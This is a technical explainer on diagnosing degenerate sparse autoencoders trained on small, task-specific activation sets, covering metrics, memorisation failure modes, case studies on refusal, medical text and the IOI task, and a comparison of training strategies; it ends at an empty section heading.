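# Diagnosing degenerate sparse autoencoders trained on small, task-specific activation sets

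## What a sparse autoencoder does and how it can degenerate on a small dataset

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as sums of a few learned directions. Researchers train SAEs because these directions often match concepts that a person can name, such as apostrophes, legal terms or Arabic script. The training set is usually hundreds of millions to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text. Many researchers work with far less, such as a few thousand refusals, a set of medical questions, or one prompt template with different names filled in. An SAE can reconstruct the activations from a dataset of that size almost perfectly even when researchers can learn nothing about the model from it.

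### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The vector's length depends on the model, and is 512 in Pythia-70M, a small open model common in SAE experiments.

The individual numbers in an activation usually can't be interpreted on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit of a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can give each concept one of these directions, but reading off one concept then also picks up a little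 of the others that overlap with it. This interference stays tolerable if few concepts are active at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small purpose-built networks and left open how much of it carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), counts overlapping directions as superposition only if some decoder can recover each concept to a stated accuracy.

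A natural remedy for superposition is to look for the directions themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that each activation $x$ is a sum $\sum_j a_j g_j$, where the $g_j$ are unknown directions belonging to the network and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. The task is to use only the activations to learn a dictionary that contains a near match for every $g_j$.

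### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE does this in two steps. For an activation $x$ of length $n$ and a dictionary of $M$ directions, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder compares $x$ with $M$ encoder directions, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. This gives $f(x)$, a list of $M$ non-negative values. The decoder multiplies each value by the corresponding decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds the products and a fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

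In the original recipe, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the values in $f(x)$ multiplied by the coefficient $\lambda$. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstructions by halving all the values in $f(x)$ and doubling the lengths of its decoder directions.

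Four ways of enforcing sparsity are in common use:

- The L1 penalty is the second term above; it also pushes down the values of latents that ought to fire, which harms the reconstruction.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so that some activations can use more latents than others.
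- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes everything below it, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

### Latents are not features

A latent is one unit of the SAE. It has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. A feature is a concept or direction that the model itself uses. Whether a given latent matches a feature is an empirical question, and most disputes about SAEs depend on the answer.

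The literature has not always distinguished the directions an SAE learns from the features of the model itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* calls both "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) instead uses "latent" for the learned directions in its public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The collection has more than 30 million latents, but Lieberum et al. note that many of them probably overlap, so the total is not an estimate of how many features the models have.

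The benchmark paper *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that begin with S. It might fire on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents fire on those instead. Someone who looked only at where it fires would label it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. A claim about a latent can still hold in either case, provided that it predicts something testable about the model.

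### The basic measures

Width is the number of latents, $M$. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation; Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range. A latent's density is the fraction of activations on which it fires. The average density across all latents is therefore L0 divided by width, or about 0.3% with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50.

A dead latent never fires. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. A dense latent fires on a large share of activations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues classify a latent as high-frequency if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Density depends on the dataset, since a latent for drug names might fire rarely on web text and often on pharmacy records. A density figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it was measured on.

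Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations, compared with the crude alternative of always answering with their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and predicting the mean activation for every input scores 0. Some papers instead report the fraction on the right, called the fraction of variance unexplained or normalised error.

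Loss recovered asks whether the model still works when the reconstruction takes the place of the activation. It uses the model's cross-entropy loss $H$, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^{*}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after setting the activation to zero. If these are 2.5, 3.25 and 10, the score is 6.75 / 7.5, or 0.9. The choice of baseline matters because zeroing an activation can raise the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

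The automated interpretability score applies to individual latents. One language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the latent. In *SAEBench*, the score is the accuracy of these predictions.

### How much data an SAE normally sees

Bricken and colleagues chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning methods partly because SAEs scale easily to very large datasets, which they thought necessary for a model trained on varied text. They trained on 8 billion activations, drawn from 250 tokens in each of 40 million contexts, and found it important never to show the same activation twice. The Gemma Scope SAEs used 4 billion tokens at a width of 16,384, 8 billion at intermediate widths, and 16 billion at a width of about a million. Gao and colleagues used up to 40 billion for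 an SAE on GPT-4. Benchmark studies use less data. Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens in its comparison of five SAE types.

Some of this training data may be unnecessary. Karvonen and colleagues saved their SAEs at several points in training and found that many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that the amount needed depended on what the SAE was for. For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference dictionary rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. An SAE can therefore reach respectable scores well before its individual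 latents stabilize.

A dataset of 2,000 prompts with 100 tokens each yields 200,000 activations if a researcher keeps the activation at every token, but only 2,000 if they keep just the one at the last token of each prompt, as is common when studying what the model is about to do. The table compares both datasets with ordinary training runs. Its third column assumes a width of 16,384 and an L0 of 50. The fourth column is for a fairly rare feature, active on one token in 100,000, and assumes that it is equally rare in all four datasets.

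| Training data | Activations | Average firings per latent | Occurrences of the rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, narrowest SAEs | 4 billion | 12 million | 40,000 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 500 million | 1.5 million | 5,000 |
| 2,000 prompts, every token | 200,000 | 610 | 2 |
| 2,000 prompts, last token only | 2,000 | 6 | 0.02 |

Even the larger of the two prompt sets is 25 times smaller than the smallest budget that Ghosh and colleagues tried. It also contains less varied data than its size suggests, because tokens from the same prompt resemble each other. If all the prompts share a template, each of its opening tokens produces the same activation in every prompt, because a typical language model computes each activation from only the current token and the ones before it.

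Repeating the same data many times raises the activation count in the training log but adds no information. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) includes a deliberate example. Its small-sample SAEs on Pythia-70M trained on 12,288 distinct activations over 32,768,000 presentations, so each activation was presented about 2,700 times. A reader who saw only the total number of presentations would think the training budget was modest but reasonable.

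### Narrow and small are different problems

A dataset is narrow if it covers one behaviour, task or domain, and small if it has few independent examples. A million medical documents form a large, narrow dataset, while 2,000 random web pages form a small, broad one. The 2,000 prompts from a single template are both narrow and small, which is probably why people so often use the two words interchangeably.

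The two datasets cause different problems. In the million medical documents, most medical concepts appear often enough for a latent to learn them, but the documents lack contrast. Anything they all share, such as the medical setting itself, hardly varies, so the SAE can absorb it into the fixed offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ without using a latent. We also can't tell from these documents whether a latent that fires on dosages would fire on the quantities in a recipe. The web pages have plenty of contrast, but most concepts appear in them at most once or twice. Collecting more web pages would fix that, while collecting more medical documents would not add the missing contrast.

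A narrow dataset can also be an advantage. The last column of the table is based on the feature being rare, but the feature is more common in a dataset about it. If it is active on one token in 100 there, the 200,000 activations contain 2,000 occurrences instead of two. This is the main argument for training on narrow data, and it holds only for the concepts that the dataset is about.

### What degeneration looks like

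An SAE is degenerate when it meets its training objective but its latents don't match features of the model. For example, Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be of no interest.

On a small dataset, an SAE of finite width can give each activation its own latent. For example, a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 1$ can do this for the 2,000 last-token activations if each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the unit vector pointing from $b_{\text{dec}}$ towards its activation. A vector's dot product with a unit vector is greatest when the two point the same way, so every activation switches on its own latent at exactly the strength needed to reconstruct it. Explained variance is 1, L0 is 1, and at least 14,384 latents are dead. Given a new prompt, this SAE returns a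 rescaled copy of the training example closest in direction.

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that without the sparsity term, an SAE could simply memorise its training data. The term is a reasonable safeguard when activations far outnumber latents, but it does not prevent memorisation when latents outnumber activations. The SAE can then store each training example in its own latent and activate only that latent for it, which is as sparse as possible. Training need not reach this extreme, but the loss does not favour a dictionary of real features over it.

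Actual SAEs go wrong in less tidy ways, often several at once. Large training runs are not immune either: Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. The failures to look for are these:

- Dead latents contribute nothing, so the dictionary is in effect narrower than its stated width.
- Dense latents fire on so much of the data that it is hard to tie them to any one concept.
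- Some latents memorise, firing on one training example or a few near-copies and standing for nothing that would recur in new text.
- A latent may merge two concepts that always occur together in the dataset, or several latents may split one concept between them.
- A second run on the same data, with a different random starting point, may produce different latents.
- A label such as "refusal" may predict a latent's firing everywhere in the dataset and fail on text from anywhere else.

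## When narrow training data has produced meaningful features

Narrow training data can help an SAE learn concepts that are rare in web text. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them for whatever lowers the loss most. Representing a concept that hardly ever occurs lowers the loss very little, so the concept may get no latent even if the model relies on it.

### Why a rare concept gets no latent

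Suppose a concept is active on a fraction $p$ of the training activations, and that it adds a vector of length $a$ to each of them, perpendicular to everything else in the activation. An SAE without a latent for the concept leaves this vector out of its reconstruction, which costs $a^2$ in squared error each time. A latent that points in the right direction can recover most of that. Under an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, its best value is $a - \lambda/2$, slightly less than the true length, and adding it lowers the average loss by

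$$p\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

This is only a rough guide because real concepts overlap, but it shows how much frequency matters. If two concepts are equally strong, representing one that is active on one token in 100 lowers the loss a thousand times as much as representing one that is active on one token in 100,000. When there are too few latents for both, the rarer concept is not represented.

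O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model can list all the London boroughs when asked, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, suggest either training a wider SAE or, with much less compute, choosing training data in which the concept is more common.

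This argument supports training on narrow data but not on small datasets, because the formula depends on how often something occurs in the training set, regardless of how many independent examples there are. In a set of 2,000 last-token activations, a quirk of one prompt has a frequency of one in 2,000, which would be high for a real concept in web text. Training therefore rewards a latent for the quirk just as it would reward one for a concept.

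### Recovering a known direction

Kissane and colleagues tested the argument on refusals, where they could compare the SAE with the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues had earlier found in chat models. This direction is the difference between a model's average activations at the last token of harmful instructions and at the last token of harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of instructions. If an SAE's latents match the model's features, a few of them should be enough to reconstruct this direction.

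Two SAEs were trained on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens, one from The Pile and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. All other settings were identical. Passages from The Pile were wrapped in the model's chat format, as if a user had typed them, so both training sets included the special tokens that mark conversation turns.

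Kissane and colleagues first passed the harmful and harmless activations through each SAE and recomputed the refusal direction from the reconstructions. The chat SAE's direction was closer to the original in both angle and length. The chat SAE also used fewer latents per activation on chat data, with an L0 of 57 against 75, so a denser code does not explain its better result.

They then asked how many latents it takes to build the refusal direction. For each latent, they subtracted its average value on harmless instructions from its average value on harmful ones, and ranked the latents by the size of the difference. They then used linear regression to find the combination of the top $k$ latents' decoder directions closest to the true refusal direction. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

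The chat SAE's latents were also easier to interpret. Its top-ranked latent fires on the chat format's special tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. The second fires in much the same places, often for sexual content. The third fires at the end of harmless requests and contributes in the opposite direction. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fires at the end of an assistant's reply, and the second fires on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm in general. This fits the frequency argument, because harmful instructions are less common on the web than text about harmful things. Kissane and colleagues describe these interpretations as shallow and possibly flawed.

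Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations, also worked better with the chat latent than with the web-text latent.

Kissane and colleagues trained another pair of SAEs on the base version of the model, from before its chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data recovered the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, and they conclude that the dataset matters more than the version of the model. But a base model has had no chat training in refusing, so the latent labelled "refusal" may represent "a harmful request has just ended" rather than "refuse now". The two nearly always occur together in the 64 pairs, as they do in most chat data, so comparing the latent with the refusal direction cannot distinguish them.

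The study is also limited to one model of half a billion parameters and one SAE type, the original kind with an L1 penalty. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset for each version of the model, without varying the random seed or the sparsity penalty. The gap between one latent and more than 32 is probably too large to be due to chance, and the base-model runs support the same conclusion, but the exact ratio could easily change in a second run.

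They also trained an SAE on only the users' instructions, without the chatbots' replies, which left 100 million tokens. It still recovered the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE, which was trained on 400 million, and it did better in many of the other comparisons too. Even this smaller dataset had 500 times as many activations as 2,000 prompts of 100 tokens would give.

### Medical text and the advantage of testing at home

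O'Neill and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should train a separate SAE for each domain instead of one general-purpose SAE per model. For medicine, they combined six public question sets into about 195,000 examples, or roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. The SAEs ranged in width from about 16,000 to about a million latents. They compared these with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text.

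Training made only about one pass through the data, but there were still many examples per latent, which matters for memorisation. At the narrowest width, with the target L0 of 20, the average latent fires about 60,000 times in 49 million tokens.

On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every sparsity level. Loss recovered was higher as well.

An SAE trained on medical questions should reconstruct medical questions better than an SAE trained on broader data, whether or not its latents mean anything. In the refusal study, too, each SAE reconstructed the kind of data it was trained on better than the other did. Some of the extra variance the medical SAE explains could come from learning the format of exam questions. About 94% of the medical examples come from a single collection of multiple-choice entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues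 gave all the sources a uniform layout.

Three other results in the paper bear on the objection. First, O'Neill and colleagues tried to predict the SAEs' reconstruction error from the activations with a linear map. They reason that if the map succeeds, the SAE has missed directions it could have learned. The error was more predictable for the Gemma Scope SAEs than for the medical SAEs, which suggests that Gemma Scope leaves out real linear structure in medical text.

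This evidence is weaker than it looks, because predictable error is partly a sign that an SAE reconstructs less. For example, if an SAE ignores its input and always outputs the same vector, its error is the activation minus a constant, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Anyone raising the objection already accepts that Gemma Scope reconstructs less of this text. The test helps rule out the possibility that Gemma Scope misses only noise, but it doesn't show whether the medical SAEs give each concept its own latent.

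O'Neill and colleagues' examples from the medical SAEs include latents for infectious mononucleosis, the femur in orthopaedic injuries, taste sensations, and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope examples include latents for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". Automated interpretability scores are about equally high for both lists, from 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical latents and from 0.91 to 0.99 for the Gemma Scope ones, where 1 is perfect. So the examples differ mainly in subject. The latent for "often" is described accurately but is of little use to someone studying diagnosis.

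O'Neill and colleagues report that the medical SAEs also score higher overall. Two details of the scoring limit what follows from this:

- They took the examples from the same medical collection that they had used for training, so the scores don't show that a latent keeps its meaning elsewhere.
- They scored only latents with at least 250 activating examples, and at most 1,000 latents. A latent that had memorised a handful of questions would never have entered the average.

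For the third result, O'Neill and colleagues paired each Gemma Scope latent with its closest counterpart in a medical SAE, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Most latents with a close match on one also had a close match on the other. These latents add similar directions to the reconstruction, and do so on similar inputs, even though the two SAEs were trained on very different text. That is hard to explain as an accident of the medical dataset. However, this evidence can't confirm the specifically medical latents, which are the reason for training on medical text, because they have no counterpart in Gemma Scope.

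The objection therefore holds for the variance figure but not for the paper as a whole, because the medical SAEs do seem to contain medical concepts that a general SAE of moderate width lacks. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features a domain requires. Their results don't establish this, since they had no list of the features the model uses for medicine.

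### A task with a known answer

Such a list exists for one very narrow task, indirect object identification, in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, here Mary. Wang and colleagues had already worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does this. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, detect the repeated name. Others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

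Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this knowledge to build a dictionary by hand. They described every prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (IO), the repeated name or subject (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). They then approximated each activation as

$$x \approx \bar{x} + v_{\text{IO}} + v_{\text{S}} + v_{\text{Pos}},$$

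where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus $\bar{x}$. They call the result a supervised dictionary, because it relies on labels that an SAE never sees.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether they could edit the model's activations using the supervised dictionary. To change Mary to Mike, they subtracted Mary's vector from the activation and added Mike's. They then compared the model's next prediction with the one it makes when they instead insert the real activation from a prompt about Mike. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for each attribute and at each stage of the computation that they tested. The vectors may not be exactly the features the model uses, but they are close enough to serve as a standard for SAEs.

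Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE on the same attention heads. The task SAEs had 1,024 latents and trained on activations from 20,000 prompts, built from two sentence templates with different names, objects and places filled in. The web-text SAEs had 8,192 latents and trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

The task SAEs did better than the web-text SAEs. Makelov and colleagues could edit the order of the names, and to a small extent the indirect object, by changing two to six of the task SAEs' latents. With the web-text SAEs, they often had to change 32 or more to see any clear effect. They also trained a control SAE on the task data with its decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. For these edits, the control did much worse than the ordinary task SAEs and about as well as the web-text SAEs. The ordinary task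 SAEs had therefore learned something useful about the task.

The comparison was not quite even, since the researchers tuned the web-text SAEs less and between 20% and 90% of the latents in them were dead. Both kinds of SAE still contained similar kinds of latents, such as ones that fired for particular names or positions. This agreement between SAEs trained on very different data is some of the best evidence that the task SAEs had found features of the model.

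In this first round, the task SAEs still fell well short of the supervised dictionary, partly because they were poorly trained. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, a later workshop paper, says that the original evaluation was exploratory and did not aim for the best performance SAEs could achieve. In a follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained new SAEs on 20,000 prompts for 2,000 passes, with better methods for reviving dead latents and more carefully chosen settings. Their gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, came close to the supervised dictionary with edits that exchanged only two latents, the same number of vectors that a supervised edit changes. TopK SAEs limited to three active latents did better still in most comparisons. In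 the final version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) describe gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with supervised features.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone with a narrow dataset, but it depended on prior knowledge of the task. For the gated SAEs, the researchers chose the penalty and training checkpoint that gave the most accurate edits, which they could measure only because they knew which attributes to edit. For the TopK SAEs, they used the last checkpoint and a fixed limit of three latents. This removes most of the selection, but they chose the limit based on their own analysis of the task. Someone who trains an SAE on an unfamiliar behaviour has neither a known set of attributes to edit nor a task analysis to guide these choices.

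### Concepts that the task SAEs missed or split

Makelov and colleagues had a list of what the SAEs should find, so they could also see what was wrong or missing. They describe two problems, both in the vector that one late attention head uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to.

They call the first problem feature occlusion. This vector carries both names, and removing either one changes the model's output by about the same amount. The task SAEs found a latent for almost every name as the indirect object, but for few as the subject. The researchers tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, 6,000 passes through the data, and 100,000 training examples, which is more than the roughly 93,000 possible combinations of names and order. No SAE had latents for more than 22 of the 216 names as the subject.

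The name vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer than those for the subject. To test whether this mattered, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations before training. As those vectors shrank, the SAEs found more subjects. They saw the same effect in a toy model made of random vectors with two different average lengths, although it faded when they accepted looser matches between latents and concepts.

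Strength therefore matters as well as frequency. The loss formula above includes both, and the frequencies are equal here because the names fill both roles equally often. But the formula explains occlusion only when latents are scarce, and they aren't scarce here: the SAE has 8,192, while the supervised dictionary has only about 500 vectors. Narrowing the data did not remove occlusion, whatever its full mechanism is. An SAE trained on refusals could likewise capture the strongest concept in the dataset and miss another that matters just as much to the model's computation.

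The second problem, over-splitting, affects the order of the names, which has only two values. Two latents should be enough to represent it, but the task SAEs often used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with the same name order. The groups hardly overlapped, and none had a clear meaning of its own.

Latents like these look memorised, so Makelov and colleagues checked by training SAEs with different random seeds and on different samples of prompts. The latents for name order resembled each other more than chance would predict, so they can't be explained entirely by accidents of one run or sample. They then studied a toy dataset of two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural dictionary has two latents, one per cloud. But an SAE with 1,000 latents, each pointing towards a random sample from the clouds, had a lower loss than this dictionary at every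 sparsity penalty they tried, even in the limit of unlimited data. This is probably because the extra latents also capture some of the scatter within each cloud.

The better-trained SAEs in the follow-up probably still split this attribute. Their latents closely resembled the supervised vectors for the indirect object but not those for name order. The SAEs were still good enough for editing, so an SAE can be useful for controlling a model even when its individual latents are misleading about which concepts the model has.

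More prompts would not have fixed either problem. The researchers noticed both only because they already knew that the subject's name should be there and that name order has two values.

### How much data the successful cases used

A collection can also be modest in size and still varied. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs separately on abstracts from 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. An OpenAI embedding model converted each abstract into a single vector, which served as one training example. Since every abstract describes a different paper, these examples are much more independent than the tokens of one prompt.

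They focused on TopK SAEs with 3,072 to 9,216 latents. With the help of an extra loss term that revives dead latents, every latent fired on at least one abstract by the end of training. They then had a language model label each latent and tested the label on six abstracts, three of which activated the latent. The median correlation between the judge model's confidence that a latent would fire and its actual firing was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. Astronomy had the larger collection of abstracts, but the two fields differ in too many other ways to attribute its higher scores to size. Smaller SAEs also scored higher, probably because their latents represented broader topics that are easier to label.

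The table compares the four cases and gives estimates of how often an average latent fires in one pass through the distinct training data.

| Case | Distinct training data | Average firings per latent | What the researchers checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, chat | 400 million tokens | 700,000 | A known refusal direction |
| O'Neill and colleagues, medicine (narrowest SAE) | 49 million tokens | 60,000 | SAEs trained on general text |
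| O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, abstracts | 153,000 or 272,000 abstracts | 800 to 1,900 | A language model's reading of the abstracts |
| Makelov and colleagues, one task | 20,000 prompts | At most 490 | A dictionary built from labels |

The numbers of firings differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so they don't establish a single threshold. In every case, though, the examples far outnumber the latents. Where each text supplies only one example, there are at least 16 abstracts per latent in the SAEs on abstracts and about 20 prompts per latent in the task SAEs. In the other two cases, the tokens outnumber the latents by thousands to one at the widths in the table. Unlike the memorising SAE described earlier, none of these SAEs had enough latents to give every example its own.

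The datasets also vary in the respects that the researchers wanted to study. The chat data contains both harmful and harmless requests, and without the harmless ones no latent could have learned the difference. The medical questions cover a range of diseases, organs and tests. Even the two-template prompts were designed to vary the names and their order independently, which allows an SAE to separate the two. A dataset containing only refusals, however large, would lack this kind of contrast for refusal.

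The outside checks vary in quality. The refusal direction and the supervised dictionary are both computed from the model's activations without an SAE, so agreement with them is evidence about the model. The labels for the abstracts are the weakest check because they show only that a latent follows a recognisable topic in the text, which it could do without matching a direction that the embedding model uses.

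The two-template prompts come closest to the datasets that many researchers have, but the favourable result depended on several conditions. There were 20,000 prompts, other researchers had already analysed the task in detail, and each of the 216 names was the indirect object at least 90 times on average. With 2,000 prompts and the same names, that average would fall to about nine. None of these studies shows that an SAE can learn meaningful features from a few thousand near-identical prompts.

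## Training from scratch, finetuning, fitting the residual or mixing data

Every narrow SAE discussed so far started from random weights and learned its whole dictionary from the narrow dataset. That dictionary has to cover grammar, punctuation and formatting as well as the behaviour under study, which is a lot to learn from a few thousand prompts. Broad text, which is plentiful, could supply most of the dictionary. Finetuning, fitting the residual and mixing data are three ways to use it instead of training from scratch on the narrow dataset alone.

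### What each method optimises

The usual SAE loss on an activation $x$ is $\ell(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ are the SAE's weights. $N$ is the narrow dataset, $B$ is broad data, and $G$ is a general SAE already trained on $B$.

- Direct training starts from random weights and minimises $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N}\,\ell(x;\theta)$. The SAE never sees broad data.
- Finetuning minimises the same quantity but starts from the weights of $G$. Latent number 500 before finetuning is still latent number 500 afterwards, so researchers can check how far each one has moved.
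- Residual fitting keeps $G$ frozen and computes what it fails to reconstruct, $e = x - G(x)$. A second, smaller SAE $R$ reads $x$ and learns to output $e$, by minimising $\lVert e - R(x)\rVert_2^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. The full reconstruction is $G(x) + R(x)$.
- Mixing trains one SAE on both kinds of data, with a share $q$ of the activations from $N$. It minimises $(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}\,\ell(x;\theta) + q\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N}\,\ell(x;\theta)$.

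*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more general form of residual fitting, which uses a sequence of any number of SAEs, each trained to reconstruct the error left by the previous ones. Each new SAE takes only that error as input, whereas $R$ in the version above takes the whole activation, which provides more information to determine when its latents fire.

### Three methods on the same textbooks

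In 2024, a researcher compared direct training, finetuning and residual fitting on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2B. Each narrow dataset contained 1 to 10 million tokens from textbooks on one subject. The general SAE had 16 latents per activation dimension, and the direct and residual SAEs had two.

Replacing the model's activations with $G$'s reconstructions raises the model's loss on the textbooks. At the same L0, finetuning and direct training removed slightly more of this extra loss than residual fitting did.

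However, finetuning produced hardly any new latents. The encoder directions barely changed, so the latents fired on the same text as before and kept the same interpretations, though each shifted slightly towards the subject. An SAE can therefore get better at reconstructing physics textbooks without gaining any latents for physics concepts.

The residual latents fired less often on web text and were less similar to anything in $G$. Two people rated random latents from the residual and direct SAEs without knowing which SAE each came from. They scored each latent from 0 (unrelated to the subject) to 2 (strongly associated with it), and the residual latents scored higher on average for both mathematics and biology. The raters also marked 22 of the 200 residual latents as especially nice, compared with 7 from the direct SAE.

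That difference is probably too large to be chance, but the ratings measured subject matter, not whether a latent matches a feature of the model. $G$ already handles verbs and commas, so $R$ gains little from latents about them, and its average rating would be higher even if some of its latents had memorised passages. One of the marked latents, for associativity, never fired on the web text that the raters checked. It may represent a rare concept or depend on the textbooks' wording.

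### Direct training

Training an SAE from scratch on the narrow dataset makes it less likely that common concepts crowd out a rare one, as the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues illustrated. Every other failure is still possible, because the dataset has to supply both examples of a concept and contrasting examples, and the SAE starts with no latents that could compete with memorised ones.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, which provides contrast for refusal. Its SAE has 12,288 latents, with 40 active per token, and was trained on 20 million tokens of activations from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each latent therefore fires about 65,000 times on average during training, although the number of independent examples depends on how much the prompts repeat.

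By contrast, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses SAEs with only 256 latents to limit overfitting during 100 passes over a small sample. This width protects against memorisation when examples far outnumber latents. But the activations have 3,584 to 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of latents, so these SAEs can't separate many overlapping concepts. They are closer to a compressed summary of the activations than to the dictionaries described earlier.

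Some evidence suggests that smaller dictionaries carry over better to new data. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trains SAEs on embeddings for medical search. When at most 256 latents were active, the smallest dictionary matched or beat the larger ones on every dataset, including several from outside the training domain. However, the paper measured search quality, which an SAE can preserve without giving each concept its own latent.

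Direct training may also be the only option when the vectors are of a new kind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs trained on one vector per conversation turn, the average of the turn's token activations. A judge model rated their latents as the more complete description of a turn in 77% of comparisons with those of a per-token SAE. The per-token latents were better for identifying a turn among ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%. Averaging also reduces the dataset to one example per turn, but the researchers still had enough data because they started with a million conversations.

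### Finetuning a general SAE

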